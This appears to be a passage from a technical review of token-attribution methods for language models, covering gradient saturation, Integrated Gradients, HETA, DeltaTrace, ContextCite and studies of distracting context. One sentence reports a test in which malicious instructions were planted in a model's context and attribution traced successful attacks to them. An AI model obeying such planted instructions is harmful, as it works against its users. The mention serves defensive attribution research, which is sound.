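With $\gamma = 1$ and $W = A$, this equals $A(I - A)^{-1}$. The main difference is that VTRACE divides the whole table by its largest entry instead of dividing each row by its total. A sentence such as "A year has 12 months", which barely depends on the prompt, would therefore pass back very little credit. The factor $\gamma$ controls how much long paths count.

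On six benchmarks for visual reasoning, VTRACE reduced the average RISE score for deleting image and text tokens by 18 percent. Part of the improvement may come from two other changes, since VTRACE also subtracts the average image or text contribution from each token's contribution and rescales the image scores relative to the text scores. The cap is a single example. Pan and colleagues' results give little support for extra passes, since RISE got slightly worse with each one, while MAS improved slightly with the first and then worsened. More paths add both evidence and error, so whether they help probably depends on how accurate the direct scores are.

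### Conversations with tools

The same problem affects AI agents, which may look something up, summarise it, and act on the summary many turns later. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline conversation in which the agent promises a full refund from the customer's travel insurance. An ordinary attribution method gave the highest score to the turn just before the promise, which confirmed the cancellation but didn't mention insurance. The promise depended on an earlier decision that the customer was eligible. That decision was based on a health reason the customer had given and an insurance entry in the booking record.

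Tokengeist finds such chains by explaining one turn at a time. It selects up to three of the highest-scoring earlier turns, explains each of them the same way, and stops when it reaches input from the user or the system prompt. If it reaches a tool result, it continues from the turn in which the agent called that tool.

Tang and colleagues collected 3,970 statements from 685 conversations, set some aside for tuning, and tested Tokengeist on the other 3,592. On the airline and retail conversations, Tokengeist with averaged attention from Llama-3.1-8B found 89.1 percent of the original sources, while a single pass found 18.6 percent. The F1 score for the links between turns rose from 20.3 to 52.5 percent, so Tokengeist was not just returning more turns.

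The high share of sources found is weaker evidence than it looks, though. When Tang and colleagues replaced attention with a simple measure of similarity between passages, repeated tracing still found 76.5 percent of the sources, even though the F1 score for links was only 14.7 percent. A method can therefore find the right sources without using anything from inside the model. Language models also produced the reference chains, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with these chains doesn't show what the model computed. The evaluation therefore mostly tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

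### How to test indirect influence

Deleting part of the prompt and checking whether the answer changes is not enough to test whether passed-back credit is faithful. In the pens example, deleting "4 pens" but keeping "3 × 4 = 12" may leave the probability of the final "12" almost unchanged. A method that correctly traced the answer to the prompt would then score badly.

Pan and colleagues avoid this by measuring the probability of the reasoning and the answer together. But FlashTrace starts from the answer alone, so the test measures something different from what the scores explain. A prompt sentence that influenced only a digression would count as important. The test also favors methods that take the reasoning into account over methods that explain only the answer. Nguyen recommends that a test change only the tokens that may receive credit, keep fixed what the contract keeps fixed, and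 measure the same number that the scores explain.

A more direct test would delete or change one sentence of the prompt, let the model write its reasoning and answer again, and record how often the answer changes. This measures the sentence's total influence, including any that passed through the reasoning. Nguyen points out that generating new text measures something different from rescoring the original text, but for passed-back credit it is close to what people usually want to know. Each sentence would need several runs, since a model that samples its words can change its answer by chance. The new reasoning may also reach the same answer by another route. The test would then show that the sentence wasn't necessary, even if the model had relied on it the first time.

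## Slopes, finite changes and ablations

Graph methods often use gradients to compute the scores they pass back through a long answer. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in a token's embedding, but removing the token is a large change and can have a very different effect.

### A slope at one point

Let $s$ scale the embedding of one token, so that $s=1$ is the actual input and $s=0$ erases the token. Its gradient times input score is the slope of the prediction with respect to $s$ at $s=1$. Suppose the token is a password, and the probability of the correct answer is

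$$f(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(12s-4)}}.$$

The probability is 0.9997 with the password and 0.018 without it, so erasing the password lowers it by 0.98. But the slope at $s=1$ is only 0.004, because the probability has almost reached its maximum. This is called *saturation*. If erasing a comma lowered the probability by 0.008 along a straight line, the comma's slope would be twice the password's, and a score based on slope would rank the comma higher.

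Conversely, the slope can be nonzero even when erasing the token changes nothing. For example, the function $4s(1-s)$ is zero at both $s=0$ and $s=1$, but its slope at $s=1$ is −4.

In the password example, explaining the logit difference $12s-4$ would avoid saturation because its slope is 12 everywhere. But saturation also occurs inside the network. An attention head that already gives a token 98 percent of its weight can hardly give it more, so the part of the gradient that passes through this weight is small.

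In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested how well different scores rank tokens for Llama-3.1-8B. They set the embeddings of the highest-ranked tokens to zero and recorded the probability of the correct next token. Then they kept only those tokens and recorded the probability again. The table shows the area under the second probability curve minus the area under the first, so higher is better.

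| Score | Factual statements | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Attention, averaged over heads | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The plain gradient did worse than random on two of the three datasets. Saturation may be one reason, but gradients in deep networks are also noisy, and the test doesn't separate the two effects. Integrated Gradients did much better, but the test favors it by using a zero embedding, which is also the method's usual baseline.

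Averaged attention did better still, despite its problems with attention sinks. The test left out special tokens, and in two of the datasets it ranked only the words of the passage or review, so the sink at the start of the prompt couldn't appear in the ranking.

### Jumps along the path

Integrated Gradients handles saturation by adding up slopes from the baseline to the input, and in the password example it gives the correct 0.98. But it misses any change that happens in a jump. Suppose a function equals $s$ below $s=0.5$ and $s+1$ from there on. As $s$ goes from 0 to 1, the function rises from 0 to 2, but its slope is 1 on both sides of the jump, so Integrated Gradients gives a score of 1, half the actual change.

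The router in a mixture-of-experts model creates such jumps whenever it switches a token to different experts. Nguyen tested whether this explains why the scores on OLMoE failed to add up. In one version, the router selected experts again at every point along the path. In the other, the experts selected for the real input stayed fixed and only their relative weights varied.

With the experts fixed, the median gap was 37 percent of the required total at 50 steps and 17 percent at 200, compared with 121 and 47 percent when the router selected them. Fixing the experts reduced the gap for all 60 questions at 50 steps and for 57 at 200. Nguyen saw the same general pattern in smaller trials on two other mixture-of-experts models. The same code gave the exact answer on a linear model, so a programming error is unlikely.

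Fixing the experts also changes what the attribution measures, because a word no longer gets credit for sending the text to a different expert. A smaller gap doesn't guarantee a better ranking of tokens. Nguyen found a rank correlation of only −0.26 between the gap and how far the ranking beat random orderings when deleting tokens, and −0.22 when inserting them.

Scores that sum exactly to the change in output can still be misread. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* gives the example $f = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, with the input at (0, 0) and the baseline at (−1, −1). Integrated Gradients correctly gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of zero, because $f$ is zero at both the baseline and the input. The paper presents this as a failure of the method, since raising $x_1$ to 2.1 would change the output. But the zero scores don't imply that the output would not respond to other changes.

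### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* how unreliable such conclusions can be. For example, suppose three functions all go from 0 at $s=0$ to 1 at $s=1$. The first is a straight line. The second reaches 1 halfway and stays there. The third reaches 2 halfway and then falls back to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all three a score of 1, because that is the total change. Yet raising $s$ slightly above 1 would increase the first function, leave the second unchanged and decrease the third.

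The theorem extends this to models with many inputs, under four conditions:

- The scores are complete. The baseline may be a single input or a spread of inputs.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.
- The input can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline puts some weight outside the range of changes in question.
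- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose someone uses an input's score to decide whether the model responds to small changes in that input. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability of detecting a response in any model that has one, and specificity the lowest probability of correctly finding none in any model that doesn't. The theorem states that

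$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1,$$

and tossing a coin already achieves 1. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but get the same score, as in the example above.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that Integrated Gradients fails on a particular trained model. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on real data, though none used language models. On tabular data, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which averages over subsets of inputs, performed close to random guessing, and simpler local methods such as gradients could do better. On images, all the methods were close to random.

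The theorem also concerns changes that stop short of the baseline. In the example with three functions, the score of 1 is exactly the effect of erasing the token, whichever function is correct. But the score can mislead when used to predict the effect of a different change, such as replacing "nine" with "ten". The embeddings of these two words may be much closer to each other than to zero, so a score measured from zero may be of little use for predicting the effect of the swap.

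Nguyen notes that the theorem doesn't cover Integrated Gradients on a mixture-of-experts model, because its scores there aren't complete. But failing to add up doesn't make the scores more informative about nearby inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model many times on changed inputs. They prove that the plain gradient is enough for very small changes.

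### Adding curvature and masking

HETA tries to make up for the gradient's blind spots by combining three measurements. The first is a gate, which estimates how much information flows from token $i$ to the target:

$$M_i = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{\ell,h} \Phi_{\ell h}(i)\,\big\lVert v_i^{(\ell h)} W_O^{(\ell h)} \big\rVert_1$$

Here $\Phi_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention rollout from token $i$ to the target for head $h$ of layer $\ell$. The second factor is the size of the token's value vector after the head's output matrix is applied, and $Z$ makes the gates sum to one.

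The second measurement is curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the target's log-probability, and HETA estimates the size of the part that belongs to token $i$. It gets this estimate, $S_i$, by multiplying $H$ by random vectors of +1s and −1s, which avoids computing the whole matrix.

The third, $I_i$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's prediction with the token and its prediction with the token masked. The final score is

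$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i),$$

with $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both set to 0.5. All three parts are non-negative, so the score cannot show whether a token supported the target or counted against it.

The curvature term doesn't fix saturation. In the password example, removing the token lowers the log-probability by 4.02, but at $s=1$ the slope is only 0.004 and the second derivative is only −0.048, because the function has levelled off there. The curvature term also misses linear effects, since a straight line has no curvature however steep it is. The random vectors are non-zero only at token $i$, so the estimate leaves out the interactions between tokens that the term is supposed to capture. The masking term does register the password's effect, because it measures the result of removing the token.

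The gate inherits attention rollout's bias towards the start of the text. In the earlier six-layer example, rollout gave the attention sink 92 percent of the credit. Even if the sink's value vector is a tenth as long as the others, the sink still gets more than half of the gate. The sink's final score may be low if masking it has little effect. But each token's score is multiplied by its share of the gate, so the sink's large share also shrinks the scores of the tokens that matter.

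According to the paper, the gate guarantees that tokens without a path to the target get no credit. This excludes very little, because softmax weights are always positive, so every earlier token has some path.

### HETA's results

HETA's main comparison uses 2,000 prompts that pair an irrelevant story with a science passage containing the answer. Two language models marked the words needed for the answer, and only words that both had marked count as evidence. The measure is

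$$\text{credit on the evidence} - \text{credit on the story}.$$

The scores for the two passages add up to one, so the result must lie between −1 and 1. Yet *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* reports 4.25 to 5.10 for its own method on four models, and 3.35 to 3.78 for the runner-up, ReAGent. The appendix repeats the definition, including the normalization, and mentions no rescaling. These figures therefore can't be values of the measure as defined, and they don't show how much credit HETA gives to distractor text.

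A comparison of HETA's parts raises a similar problem. Curvature alone scored 2.97 and masking alone 2.74, but combining them without the gate scored 1.68. Under the appendix's definition, the combined result for any single prompt must lie between the two separate results. Its average can fall below both averages only if the combined result is closer to the worse of the two on many prompts.

In other tests, HETA's advantage depends on the measure. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, HETA scored 10.3 on a measure that perturbs the input according to the attribution scores, five times as much as the best older method. On an ordinary deletion test with the same model and dataset, HETA scored 0.60, GiLOT 0.59 and Integrated Gradients 0.52. Because HETA's lead almost vanishes on this standard test, its large lead on the first is probably due in large part to the measure used.

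The best evidence for the gate comes from an experiment that replaced the five highest-scoring tokens' contributions inside the network with those from another run. The target's log-probability fell by 0.143 with HETA's ranking, 0.089 without the gate and 0.067 with gradients. But the paper also reports the same running time, 455 seconds per 1,000 examples, for texts of 512 and 1,024 tokens, even though masking every token in turn should take roughly four times as long on the longer texts. With this many inconsistencies, HETA's results need replication before anyone relies on them.

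### Slopes between two runs

DeltaTrace, by Liang and colleagues, also measures an actual change, but divides it among all the tokens at once. It runs the model twice on the same response, once with the original prompt and once with every token under study replaced by an end-of-sequence marker. The change it divides is the difference in the response's log-probability between the two runs, $\Delta F$.

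A backward pass then divides $\Delta F$ among the tokens. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies slopes at a single point. DeltaTrace uses *secant slopes*, the slopes of straight lines between the two runs:

$$\frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

Here $a$ is the input of an operation, $h$ is its output, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the original and masked runs. In the password example, the logit difference rises from −4 to 8 and the probability from 0.018 to 0.9997. The secant slope is $0.98/12 = 0.082$, and multiplying it by the change of 12 in the logit difference recovers the full change in probability, 0.98.

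Attention needs another rule, because the weights and the value vectors both change between the runs. DeltaTrace multiplies the change in each by the average of the other:

$$\Delta(PV) = \bar{P}\,\Delta V + \Delta P\,\bar{V}$$

If a weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and a value from 1 to 3, their product rises by 1.6, from 0.2 to 1.8. Multiplying each change by the average of the other factor gives the value's change $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$ of the credit and the weight's change $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$, which add up to the full rise. Because the weight's change gets credit, a token can get credit for redirecting attention, an effect that standard relevance propagation ignores.

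At the bottom of the network, the method multiplies each token's propagated slope by the change in its embedding. The scores can be positive or negative and always sum to $\Delta F$. A sentence's share is the sum of its tokens' scores.

Like Integrated Gradients, DeltaTrace explains the difference from one particular baseline. Its baseline, a prompt full of end-of-sequence markers, is a strange text, and a token's share of the difference isn't the effect of removing that token alone. The scores are also of little use for predicting the effects of small edits, because the three functions in the example above would again all get 1.

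Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with six other methods on Qwen3-8B, using 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. The table compares DeltaTrace with FlashTrace. Lower RISE scores are better. Recall covers the top 10 percent of tokens in the number tasks and the top 30 percent in variable tracking.

| Task | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, DeltaTrace | Recall, FlashTrace | Recall, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
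| 2 keywords, one number each | 0.068 | 0.072 | 46.3 | 67.2 |
| 4 keywords, one number each | 0.113 | 0.145 | 39.6 | 47.2 |
| 8 keywords, one number each | 0.352 | 0.429 | 7.7 | 13.6 |
| 1 keyword with 2 numbers | 0.069 | 0.060 | 53.5 | 77.8 |
| 1 keyword with 8 numbers | 0.183 | 0.116 | 19.5 | 25.2 |
| Variable tracking, 10 steps | 0.143 | 0.140 | 83.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH | 0.349 | 0.232 | – | – |
| MorehopQA | 0.128 | 0.070 | – | – |

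DeltaTrace had the best RISE score of all seven methods on ten tasks. The exceptions were the three tasks with several keywords, where FlashTrace did better. FlashTrace also had better MAS scores on the tasks with four and eight keywords. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, DeltaTrace found every supporting fact for 85.4 percent of the questions, compared with 75.0 percent for FlashTrace and 87.5 percent for AttnLRP.

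On the tasks with several keywords, DeltaTrace ranked more of the planted evidence near the top but did worse when those top tokens were deleted. The same thing happened on Qwen3.5-9B, so this puzzling result is unlikely to be chance. It may be because DeltaTrace divides the total change from a full prompt to an empty one among the tokens, while the first deletions in the test remove only a few tokens from a full prompt. Words outside the planted sentences, such as the keywords in the question, may also matter more to the response than the filler words inside those sentences.

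The deletion test replaces tokens with end-of-sequence markers and uses the fully masked prompt as its endpoint. DeltaTrace computes its scores with the same replacement and endpoint, which probably helps it on this test. The recall figures don't have this problem. DeltaTrace took about as long as FlashTrace on 16 examples, so speed isn't an obstacle, and it used slightly less memory.

### Fitting a model to random deletions

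ContextCite, which fits a linear formula to the effects of random deletions, needs no access to the inside of the network. Let $v_i$ be 1 if sentence $i$ stays and 0 if it goes, with both equally likely, and let $p(v)$ be the probability of the original statement after the deletions. The method looks for weights $w_i$ such that

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i.$$

The left side converts a probability into a number that can take any value, which suits a linear formula better.

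With 98 sentences and only 32 deletions, infinitely many sets of weights would fit perfectly. ContextCite chooses the weights with LASSO, which minimises the squared errors plus a penalty $\lambda\sum_i |w_i|$. The penalty pushes weights to zero, which is reasonable only if few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues confirmed that few do by counting the sentences whose removal at least doubled or halved the statement's probability.

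Their example with 98 sentences is an answer about the weather in Antarctica, and two of the sentences accounted for nearly all of it. When plotted against the formula's predictions, the measured values formed four clusters, one for each combination of keeping or deleting the two sentences. The effect of deleting both was about the sum of the effects of deleting each alone, so a linear formula worked well.

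The main tests of ContextCite used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on news summaries and two question-answering datasets, with up to 1,000 examples each. They used the same two kinds of measure as the AT2 tests. With only 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradient norms, text similarity and deleting one sentence at a time. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

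Another test planted malicious instructions in the context. When an attack succeeded, the planted instruction had the highest score more than 95 percent of the time.

Setting weights to zero removes the thousands of tiny scores that lower the Hit Ratio in long prompts. But the penalty can also zero the weight of a sentence with a small real effect. A score of zero therefore doesn't prove that a sentence is irrelevant, only that its effect was too small to justify a nonzero weight, given the number of deletions.

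### When two sentences hold the same evidence

Suppose a company report states in its introduction that revenue fell by 12 percent, and repeats the figure in a later section. The model writes "12" in its summary. Deleting either sentence alone leaves the probability of "12" unchanged, because the model can still get the figure from the other, so both sentences score zero. Any comma whose removal lowers that probability by 0.01 would rank above them.

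Random deletions help because some of them remove both sentences. Suppose the prediction is $\min(1, c)$ when $c$ copies remain, so it is 1 if at least one copy remains and 0 otherwise. The table shows the score each copy would get. The row for random deletions leaves out ContextCite's penalty and its conversion of probabilities.

| Method | 2 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
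| Deleting one copy at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Linear fit to random deletions | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Integrated Gradients or DeltaTrace | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With two copies, half of the random deletions that remove one also remove the other, so each copy gets a score of 0.5. With five copies, only one in sixteen of the deletions that remove one copy also removes the other four, so each gets a score of 1/16. ContextCite's penalty could easily reduce such a small weight to zero, and a sample of 32 deletions might not include one that removes all five copies. Integrated Gradients and DeltaTrace divide the whole effect equally among the copies, because they move all of them from the baseline together.

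Deleting sentences in pairs would reveal two copies, but 98 sentences make 4,753 pairs. Searching for sentences with similar content and deleting them as a group would take fewer runs. This would miss redundant evidence that isn't similar, such as a table from which the model could calculate the 12 percent.

### Text with holes in it

Deletion can also make an irrelevant word look important. For example, suppose a model continues "The museum opens at nine and closes at" with "five". Deleting "and" gives "The museum opens at nine closes at". The probability of "five" may fall because the sentence is now ungrammatical, even though "and" carries no information about closing times.

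Deleting whole sentences is safer than deleting single words, but it can also leave gaps. If a text begins "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She won two Nobel Prizes", deleting the first sentence removes the name that "She" refers to. The first sentence then gets credit for the answer, even if the question was only how many prizes she won.

Natural replacements avoid most of these gaps. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) used text generators to rewrite the input so that it still resembled the model's usual input. Different generators led to very similar evaluations of the attribution methods, while other ways of replacing tokens did not. The paper found that natural inputs were especially important for off-the-shelf models, which had not been fine-tuned on the test's dataset.

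Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, replace a token with every possible alternative and average the results. For a response $r$ and a prompt $x$, the score of token $i$ is

$$A_i = \log\frac{p(r \mid x)}{\sum_w p(w \mid x_{-i})\; p(r \mid x_{i \to w})},$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the prompt without its $i$-th token and $x_{i\to w}$ is the prompt with $w$ in that place. Likely alternatives count more, so nonsensical sentences have little influence on the average.

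This limits the scores of predictable grammatical words. If the actual token has probability $q$ given the rest of the prompt, the sum is at least $q\,p(r \mid x)$, so the score cannot exceed $-\log q$. A word like "at" that is 95 percent predictable can score at most 0.05, while a name with a probability of 5 percent can score up to 3.0. Scores from plain deletion have no such limit, and removing "at" could make the sentence ungrammatical.

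The same limit makes redundancy a bigger problem. When a figure appears twice, each copy is easy to predict from the other, so both scores are close to zero. An exact calculation also requires running the model once for every word in the vocabulary at every position. Shilpika and colleagues tested the score on eight models but only seven prompts, which is too few to show how well it works in general.

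### Judging methods by deletion

Most tests of faithfulness delete tokens, so they have the same two problems as the methods they evaluate. If a report gives a figure twice, deleting the top-ranked copy may have no effect, so a correct map appears to fail. The test should continue down the ranking until both copies are gone. Keeping only the top tokens is a useful second test, since one copy is then enough to preserve the answer. The two tests can rank methods differently. On questions about a passage, averaged attention did slightly better than Jantsch and colleagues' method when the top tokens were deleted, but worse when only those tokens were kept.

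Broken text causes a more serious problem for anyone trying to detect spurious attribution. An attribution map that ranks full stops and words like "of" highest may do well in a deletion test, because removing them quickly makes the text unreadable. The test would then reward spurious attribution. As a precaution against such effects, Jantsch and colleagues left the end of the prompt intact in two of their datasets, because cutting up the sentence just before the target distorts the result.

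Deleting tokens in random order is a necessary control but not sufficient, because it removes a mixture of words and punctuation. A better control would delete the same number of tokens of the same kind, for example other full stops when the highest-scoring tokens are full stops. If the prediction falls just as far, the scores have identified a type of token that the prediction depends on, not the particular tokens that led to the answer.

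A test can also favour methods that remove tokens the same way it does. Replacing tokens with zero embeddings suits Integrated Gradients, replacing them with end-of-sequence markers suits DeltaTrace, and deleting sentences suits ContextCite. A fairer comparison would use a replacement that none of the methods uses, such as changing "nine" to "ten" or swapping one essay for another. It would then repeat the test with a second kind of replacement. If the ranking of methods changes between the two tests, it reflects the choice of replacement more than the quality of the methods.

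## Irrelevant words that do change the output, and removing them from the context

A high score on an irrelevant word can be correct. In the problem about Ann's apples, the model used her brother's age, so the heat map should highlight it, and the fault is in the model. Researchers show this kind of dependence by adding or removing words and checking whether the output changes. Some have also tried to improve answers by using attribution scores to choose which words to remove from the context.

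### Irrelevant sentences in maths problems

In 2023, Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K collection. According to *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025), a single such sentence could substantially lower accuracy, even on problems the models had solved without it. Accuracy fell less when the prompt included example problems with irrelevant sentences, or when the researchers took the most common of several answers. A 2024 benchmark, GSM-PLUS, inserted sentences on the same topic as the problem, and these also misled the larger and more advanced models of the time.

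GSM-DC, the benchmark in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), builds each problem from a graph, which controls both the number of reasoning steps and the number of distractors. The error rate $E$ grew roughly as a power of the number of distractors $m$:

$$E \propto m^{\delta}$$

The exponent $\delta$ was larger for problems that needed more steps. Quadrupling the number of distractors would double the error rate if $\delta$ were 0.5, and quadruple it if $\delta$ were 1.

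Distractors led the models to choose wrong steps and also to make arithmetic mistakes, so an irrelevant number can cause errors even if it never appears in the working. Training on problems with difficult distractors helped most, including on kinds of problems outside the training data. These benchmarks predate the strongest current models and measure the effect of whole sentences, not of single words.

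### Deleting one word at a time

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, looked for single words with this kind of influence. They tested Qwen-3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters and Gemma-3 models with 12 and 27 billion. Each model wrote out its reasoning before answering. For each word of the reasoning, the researchers deleted one earlier word of the reasoning at a time, kept everything else, and recomputed the prediction. They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

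$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the predictions with and without the word, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is 0 for identical predictions and can't exceed 0.69. Most deletions changed the prediction little, but a few caused sharp jumps, including some deletions of words far from the target, so the result didn't decline smoothly with distance.

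Jiang and colleagues call a word a *pivot word* if deleting it changes the most probable next token to or from the token the model wrote. In one example, Qwen-3.5-4B had written "While they are not a" and gave "complete" a probability of 14.4 percent as the next word. Deleting an "and" 17 words earlier lowered this to 8.5 percent and made "significant" the most probable next word, at 12.1 percent.

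This definition sets no minimum for the size of the change. If two words have probabilities of 51 and 49 percent and a deletion reverses them, the deleted word counts as a pivot, even though the divergence is only 0.0002. If another deletion lowers the leading word from 90 to 60 percent and raises the runner-up from 10 to 40, the deleted word doesn't count, even though the divergence is 0.063, more than 300 times as large. Many pivot words may therefore come from near ties, which almost any change to the context could reverse.

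### The model's verdict on its own pivot words

The researchers then showed each model the problem and its reasoning with a pivot word marked, and asked whether deleting that word would change the next one. They call a "no" answer *Phantom Context Influence*. They used 100 questions each from GSM8K, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MMLU (multiple-choice exams). The Qwen models answered no for 31.3 to 79.7 percent of their pivot words, depending on the model and dataset, and the Gemma models for 10.7 to 46.4 percent. Larger models did not do consistently better.

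A model that always answered no would score 100 percent, so part of the difference between the families may come from how readily each answers yes. To interpret the rates, we would also need to know how often each model answers no about words whose deletion changes nothing.

The verdicts don't seem to depend on the model having special access to its own computation. GPT-5.6, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and human annotators also judged samples of the GSM8K pivot words, and their agreement with the models' own verdicts was between 0.55 and 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These outside judges had only the text, and the models probably relied mostly on it too. If so, the mismatch is mostly between faithfulness and plausibility, because deleting the word changes the prediction but a reader wouldn't expect it to.

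Annotators also reviewed 150 pivot words that Qwen-3.5-4B had classified as irrelevant, and rated 87 percent of them superfluous to the reasoning step. This supports the model's classifications, but the annotators were three co-authors who each labelled a separate set of 50, so there is no measure of their agreement. The sample also had no pivot words that the model had classified as relevant. If annotators had rated most of those superfluous too, the 87 percent would be much weaker evidence.

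### Reliance or damage from deletion?

Deleting a function word can change a prediction just by making the sentence ungrammatical, as with the "and" in the museum example. Deletion also shifts every later token to an earlier position, which can affect the prediction by itself.

A second analysis by Jiang and colleagues gives some idea of how much this matters. It deletes words from the prompt instead of the reasoning, and measures the effect on the whole response. For a response $r$ of $m$ tokens and a context $C$, the average log-probability per token is

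$$L(C) = \frac{\log p(r \mid C)}{m},$$

and the influence of prompt word $k$ is the absolute change in this average when the word is missing:

$$\Delta_k = \lvert L(X_{\setminus k}) - L(X) \rvert$$

$X$ is the full prompt and $X_{\setminus k}$ is the prompt without the word. The researchers examined words with $\Delta_k$ of at least 0.1. At that threshold, removing the word raises or lowers the probability of a 200-token response by a factor of about 500 million.

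They computed $\Delta_k$ in two ways, by deleting the word and by *blanking* it, which means setting the token's stored key and value vectors to zero in every layer. Blanking keeps the sentence intact and shifts no positions. On 90.3 percent of GSM8K questions, both methods gave the same word as the most influential of those Qwen-3.5-4B judged irrelevant. Broken grammar and shifted positions therefore can't explain most of these choices.

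For Gemma-3-12B the agreement was 92.0 percent, but this figure is less informative because the method found a suitable word on only 15.9 percent of that model's questions. Much of the agreement may come from questions where neither version found one.

The blanking check doesn't cover the pivot words in the reasoning, so the rates for those come only from deletion. In Qwen-3.5-4B, pivot words received 1.7 to 4.1 times the average attention, which suggests that the model was using them before deletion. But attention sinks also receive a lot of attention, and removing one changes how strongly the other tokens count. Larger effects tended to come from words that the models judged relevant. For Gemma-3-27B on TruthfulQA, 19.8 percent of prompt words with $\Delta_k \ge 0.1$ were judged irrelevant, compared with 1.4 percent of those with $\Delta_k \ge 0.3$.

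Near ties and damaged sentences may well explain a large part of the flips in the reasoning, while the influence of the selected prompt words looks more robust. But that influence isn't necessarily a fault. An "and" helps the model work out how a sentence continues, and writing "significant" instead of "complete" isn't necessarily a mistake. Accuracy is a better guide than influence, because a word that makes answers worse is a problem whatever its grammatical role.

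### Blanking one word and answering again

Jiang and colleagues propose a remedy called *Online KV Suppression*, named after the stored keys and values. The model first answers normally. The method then ranks the prompt words by $\Delta_k$ and, starting from the top, prompts the model to classify each word as relevant or irrelevant, stopping at the first one classified as irrelevant. It blanks that word, and the model generates a new response. If the model classifies no word as irrelevant, the original response stands. The procedure took 2.6 times as long as a normal answer on Qwen-3.5-4B and 1.9 times as long on Gemma-3-12B.

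The table gives accuracy in percent before and after blanking. AQUA-RAT is a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. The average also includes TruthfulQA, MMLU and GSM-Symbolic, a variant of GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K | AQUA-RAT | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 72.3 → 81.2 | 69.7 → 73.2 | 67.5 → 71.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 74.9 → 81.0 | 82.3 → 82.3 | 76.2 → 77.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 86.5 → 87.8 | 65.4 → 67.3 | 69.9 → 71.4 |
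| Gemma-3-27B | 91.6 → 93.4 | 79.1 → 80.3 | 78.5 → 79.6 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark and stayed the same in the other two. The largest gain was 8.9 points, for the smallest model on GSM8K. These figures come from a single run in which the model always chose the most probable token. When the researchers sampled five responses to each question in a subset, that model's accuracy on GSM8K rose by only 5.5 points, from 74.1 percent to 79.6 percent (the latter with a standard deviation of 2.3 points). Blanking every word on a fixed list of function words, which requires no attribution, raised accuracy to 77.5 percent in the same test. On Gemma-3-27B, however, blanking the whole list lowered GSM8K accuracy from 91.6 to 86.8 percent in the main run.

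The gains may not come from removing distractions. Many of the blanked words came from the instructions, not the problem, including "sentences", "final", "concise" and "short". If the instructions asked for a brief response, blanking "concise" could let the model reason at greater length, which would help most with arithmetic. In that case the word wasn't irrelevant, and the method would have improved accuracy by weakening an instruction. Comparing response lengths before and after blanking would be an easy way to check.

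### What the relevance check adds

Jiang and colleagues also blanked other words to see whether both the ranking and the verdict were necessary. All figures are accuracy in percent.

| Word blanked | Qwen-3.5-4B, GSM8K | Qwen-3.5-4B, AQUA-RAT | Gemma-3-12B, GSM8K | Gemma-3-12B, AQUA-RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 69.7 | 86.5 | 65.4 |
| Most influential, without a relevance check | 44.2 | 60.6 | 67.9 | 60.2 |
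| Most influential judged relevant | 71.7 | 64.3 | 82.0 | 65.0 |
| Most influential judged irrelevant | 81.2 | 73.2 | 87.8 | 67.3 |
| Random other word judged irrelevant | 75.6 | 72.4 | 87.0 | 65.0 |
| Least influential judged irrelevant | 74.5 | 70.5 | 86.1 | 65.7 |

Without the relevance check, Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.3 to 44.2 percent. The most influential word in a maths problem is often one of its numbers, so a high attribution score is a poor reason to remove a word.

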